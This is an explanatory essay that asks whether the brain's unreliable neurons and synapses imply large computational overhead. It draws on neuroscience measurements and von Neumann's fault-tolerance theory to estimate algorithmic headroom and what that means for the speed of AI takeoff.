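# How much more efficient than the brain could AI algorithms be, and what that means for the speed of AI takeoff

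## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long used the brain's computing power to estimate how much a machine with the right software would need to think about as well as a person. A machine may need less than the brain uses. Neurons and their connections fail often, and part of the brain's activity may serve only to offset these failures. Digital chips almost never fail, so a machine running the same algorithm could leave that part out, and one with a better algorithm might save much more. The size of these savings bears on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

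### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Most papers put the number in a human brain at 86 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced that figure to a single study of four male brains and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study Goriely found, of five elderly women, suggests 61 to 73 billion, and there is no clear explanation for the gap. The difference hardly matters here, because an error of a third is small compared with the other uncertainties. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), an investigation for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, rounds to 100 billion ($10^{11}$).

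Neurons connect at synapses. The brain has somewhere between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ of them, though this count is less certain than the neuron count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published averages that range from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. For the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$ in total. Nowinski cites a neocortical total half that size.

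Published average firing rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives 4 spikes per second. Electrodes in the human cortex typically record 0.1 to 1.4, according to the 2021 review *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, though some studies found 4 to 7. Recordings probably overstate the average, because for decades experimenters pushed a single electrode through the tissue until they found a cell that was firing vigorously. The 2022 review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* points out that this method oversampled active cells.

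Lennie estimated the average firing rate from the cortex's energy budget rather than from electrode recordings. The cortex burns glucose at a known rate, which fixes its supply of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Lennie subtracted the energy needed to maintain the cells and keep them charged at rest, which left about 13% of the supply for pumping back the ions that spikes let through. That pumping uses about 2.2 billion ATP molecules per spike, so the remaining supply supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. Setting all the uncertain parameters to values that reduce the energy per spike raises the estimate only to 0.94. One of those settings assumes that synapses respond to just a quarter of the spikes that reach them, because a synapse uses less energy when it fails to respond. Carlsmith gives most weight to this kind of evidence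 and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

The whole brain draws about 20 watts. It uses a fifth of the body's energy but makes up 2% of its weight. Quanta Magazine reports that concentrating on a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%.

The argument depends on what happens when a spike reaches a synapse. The spike opens channels in the end of the sending cell, and calcium flows in. The calcium can make a small sac of signalling chemical fuse with the cell's surface and release the chemical into the gap between the cells. The chemical binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which open channels there and slightly raise or lower that neuron's voltage. The expected size of this change is the synapse's *weight*, which changes as the brain learns. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

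However, the sac often doesn't release its contents. Quanta Magazine gives the chance of release as 20%, while Carlsmith cites a textbook range from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others. Much of what neuroscientists know about synapses comes from rodents. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes connections between neurons in the upper layers of human cortex as substantially reliable, so we can't assume 20% holds for every human synapse.

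### Counting in FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second. The brain may not work this way, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain means the speed a computer would need to do the brain's job.

The simplest conversion in Carlsmith's investigation counts one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, because the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Multiplying $10^{14}$–$10^{15}$ synapses by 0.1–1 spikes per second gives $10^{13}$–$10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Allowing for learning and for more complicated behaviour inside neurons raises the top of the range to $10^{17}$. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

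All of these figures are for *running compute*, the FLOP/s needed to operate a mind or model at a given speed. *Training compute* is the total FLOP a mind or model spends on learning to reach a given ability, and it is usually far larger. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier, which needs around $10^{10}$ FLOP to label one picture and took around $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. The two quantities are linked because training consists largely of running the model repeatedly. If each run takes a tenth of the compute and the model needs the same number of runs, training also takes about a tenth of the compute. But we can't work out how many runs a learner needs from how often synapses fail.

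### The argument in five premises

The route from unreliable neurons to a fast takeoff goes as follows.

1. Much of the brain's computation offsets the unreliability of its components.
2. Digital chips do not need that part.
3. So human-level cognition needs far less computation than brain-based estimates imply.
4. Existing hardware far exceeds that smaller need.
5. So once someone finds the key algorithmic insight, AI capabilities rise very fast.

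Premise 2 looks the safest. Engineers drive transistors at high voltages so that random fluctuations are less likely to make a 0 look like a 1, as Discover magazine explains. This reliability takes more power, but it doesn't require the program running on the chip to perform extra operations.

Premises 3 and 5 are worded as conclusions, but each adds new assumptions. Premise 3 assumes that brain-based estimates include the offsetting activity. An estimate that left it out would need no correction. Premise 5 assumes that only one insight is missing and that a system built on it could learn quickly. The system might not learn quickly, because hardware that can run a mind may be far too weak to train one.

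The premises also depend on each other less than they seem to. Even if premise 1 is false, human-level cognition might need far less computation than the brain performs, because a better algorithm exists. Existing hardware might also exceed the need even at the full brain-based figure. If premise 1 failed, that would therefore weaken the case for a fast takeoff but not refute it.

### Headroom

A machine could get by on less computation than the brain because its parts are better or because its algorithm is better, and the two call for quite different evidence. To keep them apart, take three quantities, all in operations per second and all for the same performance at the same speed:

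- $C_{\text{brain}}$, the operations the brain performs;
- $C_{\text{alg}}$, the operations the brain's algorithm would need on components that never fail;
- $C_{\text{min}}$, the fewest operations that any algorithm would need.

Headroom, measured from the brain, is then

$$\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{brain}}}{C_{\text{min}}} = \log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{brain}}}{C_{\text{alg}}} + \log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{alg}}}{C_{\text{min}}}$$

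The term with $C_{\text{brain}}/C_{\text{alg}}$ is the *implementation saving*, which comes from running the same algorithm on better components. The term with $C_{\text{alg}}/C_{\text{min}}$ is the *algorithmic gain*, which comes from using a better algorithm than the brain's. The logarithm expresses each saving in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the savings can be added rather than multiplied. As an example with invented numbers, if the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, its algorithm would need $10^{14}$ on perfect parts, and the best possible algorithm would need $10^{12}$, then the headroom is three orders of magnitude, one from implementation and two from the algorithm. An AI system that uses more computation than the brain for the same work has more headroom by the same factor.

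$C_{\text{min}}$ makes sense only if memory is limited. Otherwise, a machine could store a response to every possible input in an absurdly large table and would need hardly any operations. Carlsmith rules out such tables by assuming that memory is ample but not unrealistically so, and the definition here needs the same assumption.

Measurements of the brain help estimate $C_{\text{brain}}$ and perhaps $C_{\text{alg}}$, but they are a much weaker guide to $C_{\text{min}}$. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only example is an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but not how many fewer would do.

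At least one puzzle suggests that far fewer would. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion, and they ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to deal with 10 bits. But a short output can require any amount of computation (a chess move conveys only a few bits), so the puzzle doesn't provide an estimate of $C_{\text{min}}$. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's investigation, instead expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. If a human-level machine must do even one such task, $C_{\text{min}}$ for everything it must do is not far below $C_{\text{brain}}$, and both terms of the headroom are small.

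### From a share to a factor

It is natural to talk about overhead as a share of the brain's activity, but forecasts run on factors. If a share $f$ of the brain's operations does nothing except offset failures, the algorithm itself needs only the remaining $1-f$. That makes $C_{\text{alg}} = (1-f)\,C_{\text{brain}}$, and the overhead factor is

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{brain}}}{C_{\text{alg}}} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

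| Share of operations that is overhead ($f$) | Overhead factor ($R$) | Implementation saving (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |

If half of the brain's activity were error correction, a machine would need half as much computation, which is a small change when estimates span four orders of magnitude. Only shares above about 90% shift a forecast by an order of magnitude or more. In that range, small errors in $f$ matter a great deal, because $R$ differs tenfold between 99% and 99.9%. So for the argument to work through unreliability alone, "much" in premise 1 has to mean nearly all.

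The quantity $f$ is a share of operations, and one cannot infer it from the brain's energy budget. The brain uses almost as much power at rest as when it is working hard, but this does not mean that $f$ is 95%. The resting load covers maintaining membrane voltages, regulating the body and mind-wandering, and its size is not evidence of how much error correction the brain does.

### Energy, running and learning

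People who call the brain efficient, or inefficient, may have any of three things in mind.

*Energy efficiency* is useful work per joule. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calculates that 1,000 kilowatt-hours could run a human brain for six years or train the language model BERT for 80 hours on 64 graphics chips. The brain appears far more efficient, but the two do different jobs, and the comparison doesn't show how many operations either performs. The number of operations and the energy each one takes can vary separately. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, observed that anyone who assumes an operation count for the brain and then calculates its energy use per operation can get any answer they want. The brain also doesn't spend all of its roughly 20 watts on computation. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*,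 attributed about 0.2 watts to computation in the cortex and more than twenty times as much to long-distance communication. This was a first audit, and they later revised its figures.

Headroom measures *running efficiency*, which is how little computation a trained system needs for a given performance. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs around $10^{10}$ FLOP per picture, while Carlsmith gives $10^9$ for the later EfficientNet-B2. This tenfold saving came from a better design and would appear on any chip.

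*Learning efficiency* concerns how much experience and computation a system needs to acquire an ability. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. This comparison slightly understates the program's efficiency, because it ended up stronger than any human player. With an overhead factor of 1,000, a machine running the brain's algorithm on reliable parts would need a thousandth of the computation for each game, but it would still have to play just as many games.

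## How unreliable neurons and synapses are, and what counts as overhead

To test premise 1, we need to know how often the brain's parts fail and how much of its activity exists only to compensate for those failures. Neuroscientists have measured the failure rates quite well. The amount of compensating activity is harder to estimate, because cells that average out noise usually have other functions too, and some of what looks like noise in a recording is a signal the experimenter couldn't see.

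### Synaptic failure

Allen and Stevens (1994), in *An evaluation of causes for unreliability of synaptic transmission*, stimulated the incoming fibres in slices of the hippocampus so weakly that only one or a few synapses onto the recorded neuron were active. More than half of the spikes produced no response. Allen and Stevens ruled out the electrode failing to start a spike, the spike dying out where the fibre branches, and the low temperature of the slices as significant causes. They concluded that the failures come mainly from the random release of signalling chemical at the synapse. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, use a failure rate of about 50% as biologically realistic, citing recordings from the 1990s by Stevens and Wang and by Hessler and colleagues.

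When one release site fails, a signal can still pass between two neurons if they share other sites. Maass and Zador (1999) note in *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units* that some hippocampal neurons often contact each other through a single site, while pairs in the cortex typically share several. If five sites each release transmitter on half of spikes, independently of each other, all five fail on only 3% of spikes. At the 20% release rate that Quanta Magazine gives, all five would fail on 33%. Having several sites per connection is one possible explanation for the substantial reliability that Eichler and colleagues describe in human cortex.

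Some of this randomness is partly predictable. The chance of release differs from site to site and changes with the spikes that came just before, which an average failure rate doesn't show. A synapse that usually fails on the second of two quick spikes may be filtering its input. When release happens, the size of the response varies from one spike to the next, typically with a standard deviation of more than a fifth of the mean. The number of molecules in each sac (around 2,000) and the place where the sac opens also vary.

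### Variable spiking

Neurons in a living brain fire differently each time the animal sees the same thing. The usual measure of this is the *Fano factor*, the variance of the spike count over repeated trials divided by its mean. A neuron that fires exactly 20 spikes every time has a Fano factor of 0. If its spikes came at random at a fixed average rate (a Poisson process), the variance would equal the mean and the Fano factor would be 1. With a mean of 20 spikes, the count would typically differ from the mean by four or five.

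Softky and Koch (1993), in *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration*, analysed recordings from about 250 neurons in two visual areas of awake macaques. The variance of the spike count was scattered around the mean in the primary visual cortex, and equal to the mean or higher in MT, an area that processes motion. These cells can therefore be summarised by a Fano factor (the variance divided by the mean) of about 1, although other cortical neurons have values closer to 0, and a single neuron's variability can depend on the stimulus.

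The result was a puzzle, because a neuron that adds up many small random inputs should fire quite regularly. Softky and Koch took 20 millivolts as the rise in voltage that makes a neuron fire and 0.5 millivolts as the most that one input contributes. The neuron then needs at least 40 inputs per spike. If they arrive at random, the gap between two spikes is the sum of 40 random waits, and long and short waits largely cancel. The standard deviation of the gap, as a fraction of its mean, is

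$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.16$$

The monkeys' neurons had values between 0.5 and 1. To get above 0.5 in this model, a neuron would have to fire after three inputs or fewer.

Synaptic failure doesn't close the gap, because the model already assumes that inputs arrive at random, and randomly dropping some of them leaves another random stream at a lower rate. Softky and Koch instead suggested that cortical neurons respond to inputs that coincide within about a millisecond, or that many inputs arrive in synchrony.

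### Channel noise and cell loss

Spikes depend on protein channels that open and close at random. In a thick axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes), this randomness averages out over many channels. But many of the axons that link nearby cortical neurons are only about 0.3 micrometres across, and below that width a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike. These chance spikes become exponentially more common as axons get thinner. An axon thinner than 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres would be useless for communication, and the thinnest axons in nature are about that wide. In simulations of very thin axons, channel noise stops fewer than 3% of spikes, though it can shift their timing by milliseconds.

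Neurons also die, but slowly enough compared with a thought that the brain has time to repair the damage through learning, so cell death probably adds little overhead. Even if a tenth of all neurons died over a lifetime, starting with a tenth more than necessary would roughly make up the number. But spare cells can't restore a memory that only the dead cell held, so the brain would also need to spread its memories over several cells. Keeping two full copies of everything would mean an overhead factor of 2, and spreading each memory thinly over many cells could add less overhead.

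### Signals that look like noise

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether the mechanism that produces spikes is itself noisy. They injected current directly into ten neurons in slices of rat cortex while drugs blocked the synapses. When the current was constant, the timing of the first spike varied across trials by only 0.6 milliseconds, but by the end of the 0.9-second pulse the spread had grown to 31 milliseconds.

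Then they used a current that fluctuated like the summed input from many synapses, with exactly the same fluctuations on every trial. The spikes now recurred with a precision of about a millisecond, and of less than a millisecond for the best-timed responses. The spike count varied by only about 5%, which at these firing rates gives a Fano factor of roughly 0.05. The spike-producing machinery therefore adds very little to the variability that Softky and Koch measured, most of which must come from the neuron's input.

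That input includes synaptic failures, which Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately left out. It also includes everything other neurons are sending, which an experimenter who controls only the picture on a screen knows almost nothing about. Stevens and Zador (1998), in *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons*, injected artificial synaptic currents into neurons in cortical slices. Synchronous inputs could reproduce the irregular firing of a waking brain, but independent inputs couldn't. Synchrony implies that the input has some structure, as one would expect if the irregularity carried information. This isn't proof, since neurons could also fire together for no useful reason.

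There is good evidence that some of the variability is noise. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) worked with living rats and estimated that one extra spike in one cortical neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it contacts, so a single chance event can spread quickly. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by a few millivolts and that this variation carries no information. They concluded that the cortex relies mainly on firing rates and makes little use of exact spike times. This is compatible with Mainen and Sejnowski's result, because each neuron can respond precisely to its input even though that input never repeats precisely.

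This amplification can happen without faulty parts. In a network with the same wiring and perfectly reliable neurons, any small difference in the starting state would grow in the same way, and a living brain never starts from the same state twice. If the brain spends part of its activity coping with the resulting variability, a machine running the same algorithm might have to do so too. So we can't infer from a Fano factor of 1 how often components fail, let alone how much activity offsets the failures.

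### A counterfactual test

An activity counts as unreliability overhead if the same algorithm would not need it on parts that never failed. To test this, we can imagine replacing every unreliable part with one that always does what the original does on average. For example, a synapse that transmits a fifth of the time would become one that always transmits, with a fifth of the effect. We would then remove as many neurons, synapses and spikes as possible without making the system slower or worse at its job, and count what we removed as overhead. We could merge copies to do this, but not switch to a cleverer method, because that would be an algorithmic gain.

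Under Carlsmith's simplest conversion, a spike on the connection with five release sites counts as five operations if each site is a separate synapse. If the five sites exist only to make sure the signal gets through, one reliable synapse can replace them all, and the overhead factor is 5. But if they sit on different branches of the receiving neuron and take part in separate calculations there, all five are needed, and the factor is 1.

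Some of the resources the brain uses for reliability don't count as computational overhead. If ion channels were less noisy, axons could be thinner, which would save space and energy. But the number of spikes and synapses would stay the same, so a machine would still need as many FLOP/s.

### Failures that save energy

Malkin et al. (2023) ask why so many synapses transmit signals less reliably than they seem able to, and the most likely answer is that this saves energy. As they recount, Laughlin and colleagues showed in 1998 that a connection in the retina can become more precise by adding synapses and averaging out their noise, but it then uses more energy per bit of information.

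Levy and Baxter went further in a 2002 paper, arguing that transmission failures can make a neuron more efficient. A neuron receives thousands of inputs but has only one output, which at any moment is either a spike or nothing. If it fires in one of every 20 short time windows, its output can carry at most 0.29 bits per window. If every input got through, the neuron would receive far more information than it could send on. Letting some transmissions fail saves energy, and up to a point the output loses little information. The best failure rate Levy and Baxter derived from this trade-off fell within the range that physiologists observe.

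Direct measurements support the general idea that synapses favour energy efficiency over fidelity. Harris and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, artificially strengthened the response to each input at a synapse on the route from the eye to the cortex. The synapse could then pass on up to four times as much information per second. But, as *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* summarises this work and a later study of synapses in the cortex, the information per joule was highest at the natural strength. (These experiments changed the strength of the response and not the chance of release, so they support Levy and Baxter only indirectly.)

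A failed transmission is an absence of activity, so it can't itself be overhead. If Levy and Baxter are right, many failures don't need correcting either, because the neuron wouldn't have used the lost information. That counts against premise 1, which depends on a high failure rate being a sign that correction adds a lot of overhead. The high rate may instead be a sign that the brain can tolerate failures with little overhead.

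The failures do affect the operation count in another way. Carlsmith's conversion includes every spike that reaches a synapse, whether or not the synapse transmits it. If four in five transmissions fail, only a fifth of the counted operations have any effect. A machine could try to skip the rest, but it would have to choose at random which ones to skip, and drawing a random number can take as much computation as the addition it avoids. Skipping operations in large blocks might save some computation, but at most a factor of 5, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

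### Randomness that does a job

Some algorithms need randomness. An animal that always repeats its best known action never finds a better one, so it has to explore. A brain might also represent uncertainty by sampling, which means producing many random guesses and seeing how widely they spread. If it needs 100 guesses to judge how far away a branch is, a machine running the same algorithm needs 100 guesses too. The machine is slightly worse off, because it has to do extra work to generate the randomness that neurons already produce. Someone might find a formula that gives the answer without guessing, but that would be a different, better algorithm.

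In learning, randomness can act as *regularisation*, which discourages a learner from memorising its examples. Engineers add it deliberately by switching off random units of an artificial network during training. *Noise Helps Optimization Escape From Saddle Points in the Synaptic Plasticity* proposes that noise can also push a learner away from saddle points, where progress stalls even though the error could still be reduced. Neither benefit means that the finished system needs the noise. Engineers usually turn the random switching off after training and scale the network's connections to match the average, which is the same replacement used in the counterfactual test. The test therefore has to be applied separately to learning and running, because noise can be essential for learning but unnecessary for running.

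Noise also helps neurons detect weak signals. A signal too faint to make a neuron fire can reach the threshold when a little noise adds to it. Experimenters have found this effect, called stochastic resonance, in crayfish, paddlefish and the human sense of balance. The noise helps because a neuron can only fire or stay silent, a limit it would have even if it never made a mistake. A computer could pass the faint signal along as a small number, without the noise.

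### Populations that average and compute

Any large overhead factor from premise 1 will probably come from groups of neurons that carry the same signal. When a receiving neuron adds up $N$ inputs with independent noise, the signal grows in proportion to $N$ but the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so 100 neurons give a signal-to-noise ratio ten times that of one. If the group served only to reduce noise, one reliable neuron could replace all 100, and the group's overhead factor would be 100.

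Real groups are rarely so simple. Neurons in MT respond to motion, but each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction. One receiving neuron can average over a group to estimate a direction better, while another uses some of the same cells to detect a turn. Making every cell reliable would remove the need for some of them, but certainly not for 99 in every 100. Averaging also can't remove noise that the neurons share, however many there are. A large group is therefore weak evidence of a large overhead, and measurements of how much neurons duplicate each other are more informative.

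Low firing rates are another reason to use groups of neurons, separate from unreliability. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a neuron is silent in 90% to 99% of all tenth-of-a-second windows, so even a perfectly reliable neuron couldn't signal by its firing rate, within a tenth of a second, whether something is moving slowly or fast. A hundred neurons firing once per second on average produce about ten spikes in that time, which is enough for a rough estimate. A chip can represent the speed with one number. This saves a lot, but the saving comes from replacing coarse signals with finer ones.

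### Workarounds for other limits

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives two examples of work that the brain may do only because it runs on neurons. One is in vision, where artificial networks often use *weight sharing*: they learn one set of weights for detecting edges and apply it everywhere in the picture. The brain cannot copy weights from one place to another. Byrnes thinks the primary visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which handles a tiny part of the view and has to learn edge detection for itself.

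This duplication would remain even if synapses never failed, so it isn't unreliability overhead. It also has almost no effect on the compute needed to run the network. A network with shared weights stores its edge detector once, but applying that detector at every location takes as many operations as applying a separate one at each. Sharing weights saves memory and makes learning more efficient, since an edge anywhere in the picture helps train the detector for every location.

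The other example is the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals between neurons. If so, a machine with fast signals could leave most of it out. This reading is contested, and a robot with slow motors might still need something similar. But even if Byrnes is right, a brain whose neurons never failed but were just as slow would still need a cerebellum.

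Although all of these savings require better hardware, they belong in the second term of the headroom equation, $C_{\text{alg}}/C_{\text{min}}$, because $C_{\text{alg}}$ assumes parts that never fail but are otherwise like the brain's. We can't learn whether a chip needs a cerebellum by measuring how often synapses fail, so any savings from leaving out the cerebellum can't be used to argue for a large unreliability overhead.

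### Can one separate the algorithm from its parts?

The most serious objection to this exercise is that evolution shaped the brain's algorithm and its components together. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, treat computation and energy use as a joint problem in which the two trade off against each other. On this view, evolution did not start with a clean algorithm and add error correction later. With reliable neurons, it might have produced quite a different algorithm, in which case the question of what "the same algorithm" would need has no definite answer.

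Recent evidence on synapses makes the objection stronger. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, reanalysed five published datasets on synapses in the visual cortex and hippocampus, recorded before and after the synapses changed strength. They found that synapses sit close to the lowest energy cost at which their level of precision is possible. In their best-fitting model, precision (one over the variance of the response, $\sigma^2$) rises with the fifth power of the energy budget $E$:

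$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \propto E^5$$

The paper inferred each synapse's energy budget from the mean and variance of its responses, rather than measuring energy directly, and then predicted the variance after the change. The exponent therefore depends on which model of energy use the paper assumes.

If the relationship is roughly right, a synapse can halve its variance for about 15% more energy, because $2^{1/5} \approx 1.15$. Adding a second identical synapse and averaging the two would also halve the variance, but would take 100% more energy. Where the brain badly needs precision, improving a synapse would therefore take much less energy than duplicating it. Consistent with this, when Malkin et al. optimised artificial networks for both performance and energy, the synapses that mattered most to the task ended up with the least noise. This suggests that the brain can tolerate much of the noise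 we see, and that massive duplication to cancel it would be a strange design. Limited space inside the brain and the limits of the release machinery could still make duplication worthwhile in places.

So the objection is right that the boundary between the algorithm and overhead is partly a matter of choice. There is no overhead if we описe each random synaptic failure as a step of the algorithm, but everything above the theoretical minimum looks like overhead if we describe the algorithm only as "recognise faces". A workable description lies in between and specifies which quantities each group of neurons represents and how the brain combines them. Two careful researchers could still disagree about a particular group, and their estimates of overhead might differ by a factor of 2 or 3.

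An error of that size matters less than it might seem. Defining the algorithm differently moves savings between the two terms of the headroom but doesn't change the total. Also, to judge premise 1, we only need to know whether the overhead factor is closer to 2, 100 or 1,000.

Researchers could also measure overhead in this sense with artificial networks. They would train networks on the same task with and without noise like the brain's, including synapses that fail half the time, and find the smallest network of each kind that reaches a given score. Dividing the number of operations the noisy network uses by the number the noiseless one uses gives an overhead factor for that task. This factor could be higher than the brain's, because evolution has had far longer than any training run to find efficient ways to compute despite noise.

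## What reliable computation with unreliable parts costs

Mathematicians have also studied overhead by asking how many unreliable parts it takes to do the work of one reliable part. In some of their designs for reliable machines, the answer is tens of thousands. If the brain worked like those machines, premise 1 would be true.

### Voting with faulty voters

The basic part in this theory is a gate, a device that takes a few yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. Each time a gate operates, it gives the wrong output with some small probability $p$. An obvious remedy is to build three copies of a machine and go with the majority, but whatever counts the votes is itself a gate that can fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to compute reliably anyway. His construction,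 which appeared in print in 1956, works like this:

1. Build three separate copies of everything that produces a given signal, so that their errors are independent.
2. Send the three results to a voter, a gate that outputs whatever at least two of its inputs agree on.
3. Pass the voted signals to the gate that does the next piece of computing.
4. Treat everything built so far as a single machine, make three copies of it, and repeat until the computation is finished.

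If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, then at least two of the three are wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. Allowing for the voter's own failures, its output is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = p + (1-2p)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

In one of von Neumann's examples, gates fail 0.41% of the time and signals are wrong 2% of the time. The chance that two or more of a signal's three copies are wrong is only 0.12%, and the voter's own failures raise the error rate to 0.53%. The next computing gate takes three different signals, and an error in any of them could make its output wrong, so its error rate is at most $3 \times 0.53\% + 0.41\%$, or about 2%. This is no higher than the signals' original error rate, so the process can continue for any number of steps without becoming less reliable.

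Each extra step triples the number of gates needed for all the steps before it, so a computation 160 steps deep would need $3^{160}$, or about $2 \times 10^{76}$, times as many gates. Von Neumann called this impractical and offered a better design, in which a bundle of parallel lines carries each signal throughout the computation. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each step, extra gates compare randomly shuffled lines from the same bundle and push the share of active lines back towards 0% or 100%. A single line can't be more reliable than the last gate on it, but a bundle can because it fails only when many lines fail together.

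*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a recursive version that combines tripling with bundles. Three copies of each input go through nine gates, and three faulty voters reduce the nine outputs to three. This assembly then replaces a single gate in a larger assembly of the same kind, and so on. After five rounds, each signal travels on $3^5 = 243$ lines.

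### Thresholds and overhead

All these designs fail if the gates are too unreliable, because the correcting gates then add more errors than they remove. For the recursive version, Zlokapa and colleagues found by simulation that this limit, called the *threshold*, is a failure rate of about 2.36%. Below a design's threshold, enough rounds can make the error as small as anyone wants. Each round roughly squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. Gates that fail 1% of the time start at a ratio of 0.42, and four rounds bring it to 0.18, 0.03, 0.001 and 0.000001.

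A better design can raise the threshold, but only so far. The standard benchmark is the NAND gate, which outputs "no" only when both its inputs are "yes" and which can perform any computation if there are enough of them. As Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts, Evans and Pippenger showed that NAND gates can compute anything reliably if they fail less often than

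$$\frac{3-\sqrt{7}}{4} \approx 8.9\%$$

Unger proved that no other choice of two-input gates does better. At or above this rate, the output can depend on only a limited number of inputs, however large the machine. The proof covers *formulas*, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to just one other gate. Unger conjectured that the same limit holds for circuits in general.

Synapses fail far more often than 8.9% of the time, but brains could still compute reliably, because a neuron has thousands of inputs rather than two, and gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. Unger's formula for gates with an odd number of inputs puts the threshold at 16.7% for three inputs and about 48% for 1,001. Synapses also fail differently from gates. A synapse that stays silent half the time is still informative whenever it responds, whereas a gate that gives the wrong answer half the time is no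 better than a coin toss. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) shows a related advantage for gates that have a third possible output, which can signal that something went wrong. Two-input gates of this kind can tolerate a failure rate of up to 16.7%.

Suppose that a computation would need $G$ perfect gates and may fail with probability at most $\epsilon$. Von Neumann argued that with unreliable gates, the number of gates has to grow by a factor proportional to $\log(G/\epsilon)$, which Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made rigorous. Tan and colleagues note that the more general modern result is *polylogarithmic*, meaning that the factor grows no faster than some power of the logarithm. Either way, a much larger or more reliable machine needs only slightly more overhead per gate. For example, increasing $G/\epsilon$ from a million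 to a trillion only doubles its logarithm.

Slow growth doesn't mean that the overhead is small, though. In the recursive version, each round replaces one gate with nine gates and three voters, so five rounds multiply the number of gates by at least $12^5$, or about 250,000. The bundles are cheaper but still large. Von Neumann calculated how often an operation would go wrong if its gates failed 0.5% of the time:

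| Lines per bundle | Chance that an operation goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 2.8 in 10 billion billion |

The bundles have to be this large partly because 0.5% is already close to half of this design's threshold, which is 1.07%.

Von Neumann applied the table to the brain. He assumed $10^{13}$ basic units, each operating ten times a second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. This required bundles of about 23,000 lines. Allowing an error every six months, or 20,000 times as often, only reduced the bundles to 19,000 lines. His design uses three gates per line, so the overhead factor would be roughly 60,000 to 70,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

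Von Neumann didn't think this settled how the brain works. Neurons seem to convey quantities by how often they fire rather than sending strict yes-or-no messages, and the path from the senses to the muscles may cross only about ten synapses, which leaves few steps for errors to build up. Warren McCulloch, who helped found the mathematical study of neural networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was also unhappy with his findings because they required more reliable neurons than he could expect in real brains.

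### Why averaging is weaker than voting

Voting works well for yes-or-no signals because they have only two valid values. If 15 copies are each independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote taken without error is wrong about once in 30,000 votes. But many signals in the brain represent quantities, such as the speed of a ball, and the obvious way to combine noisy copies is to average them. Averaging $N$ neurons reduces the standard deviation of independent noise only from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so 15 neurons still leave about a quarter of it. Reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000 neurons, and each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many.

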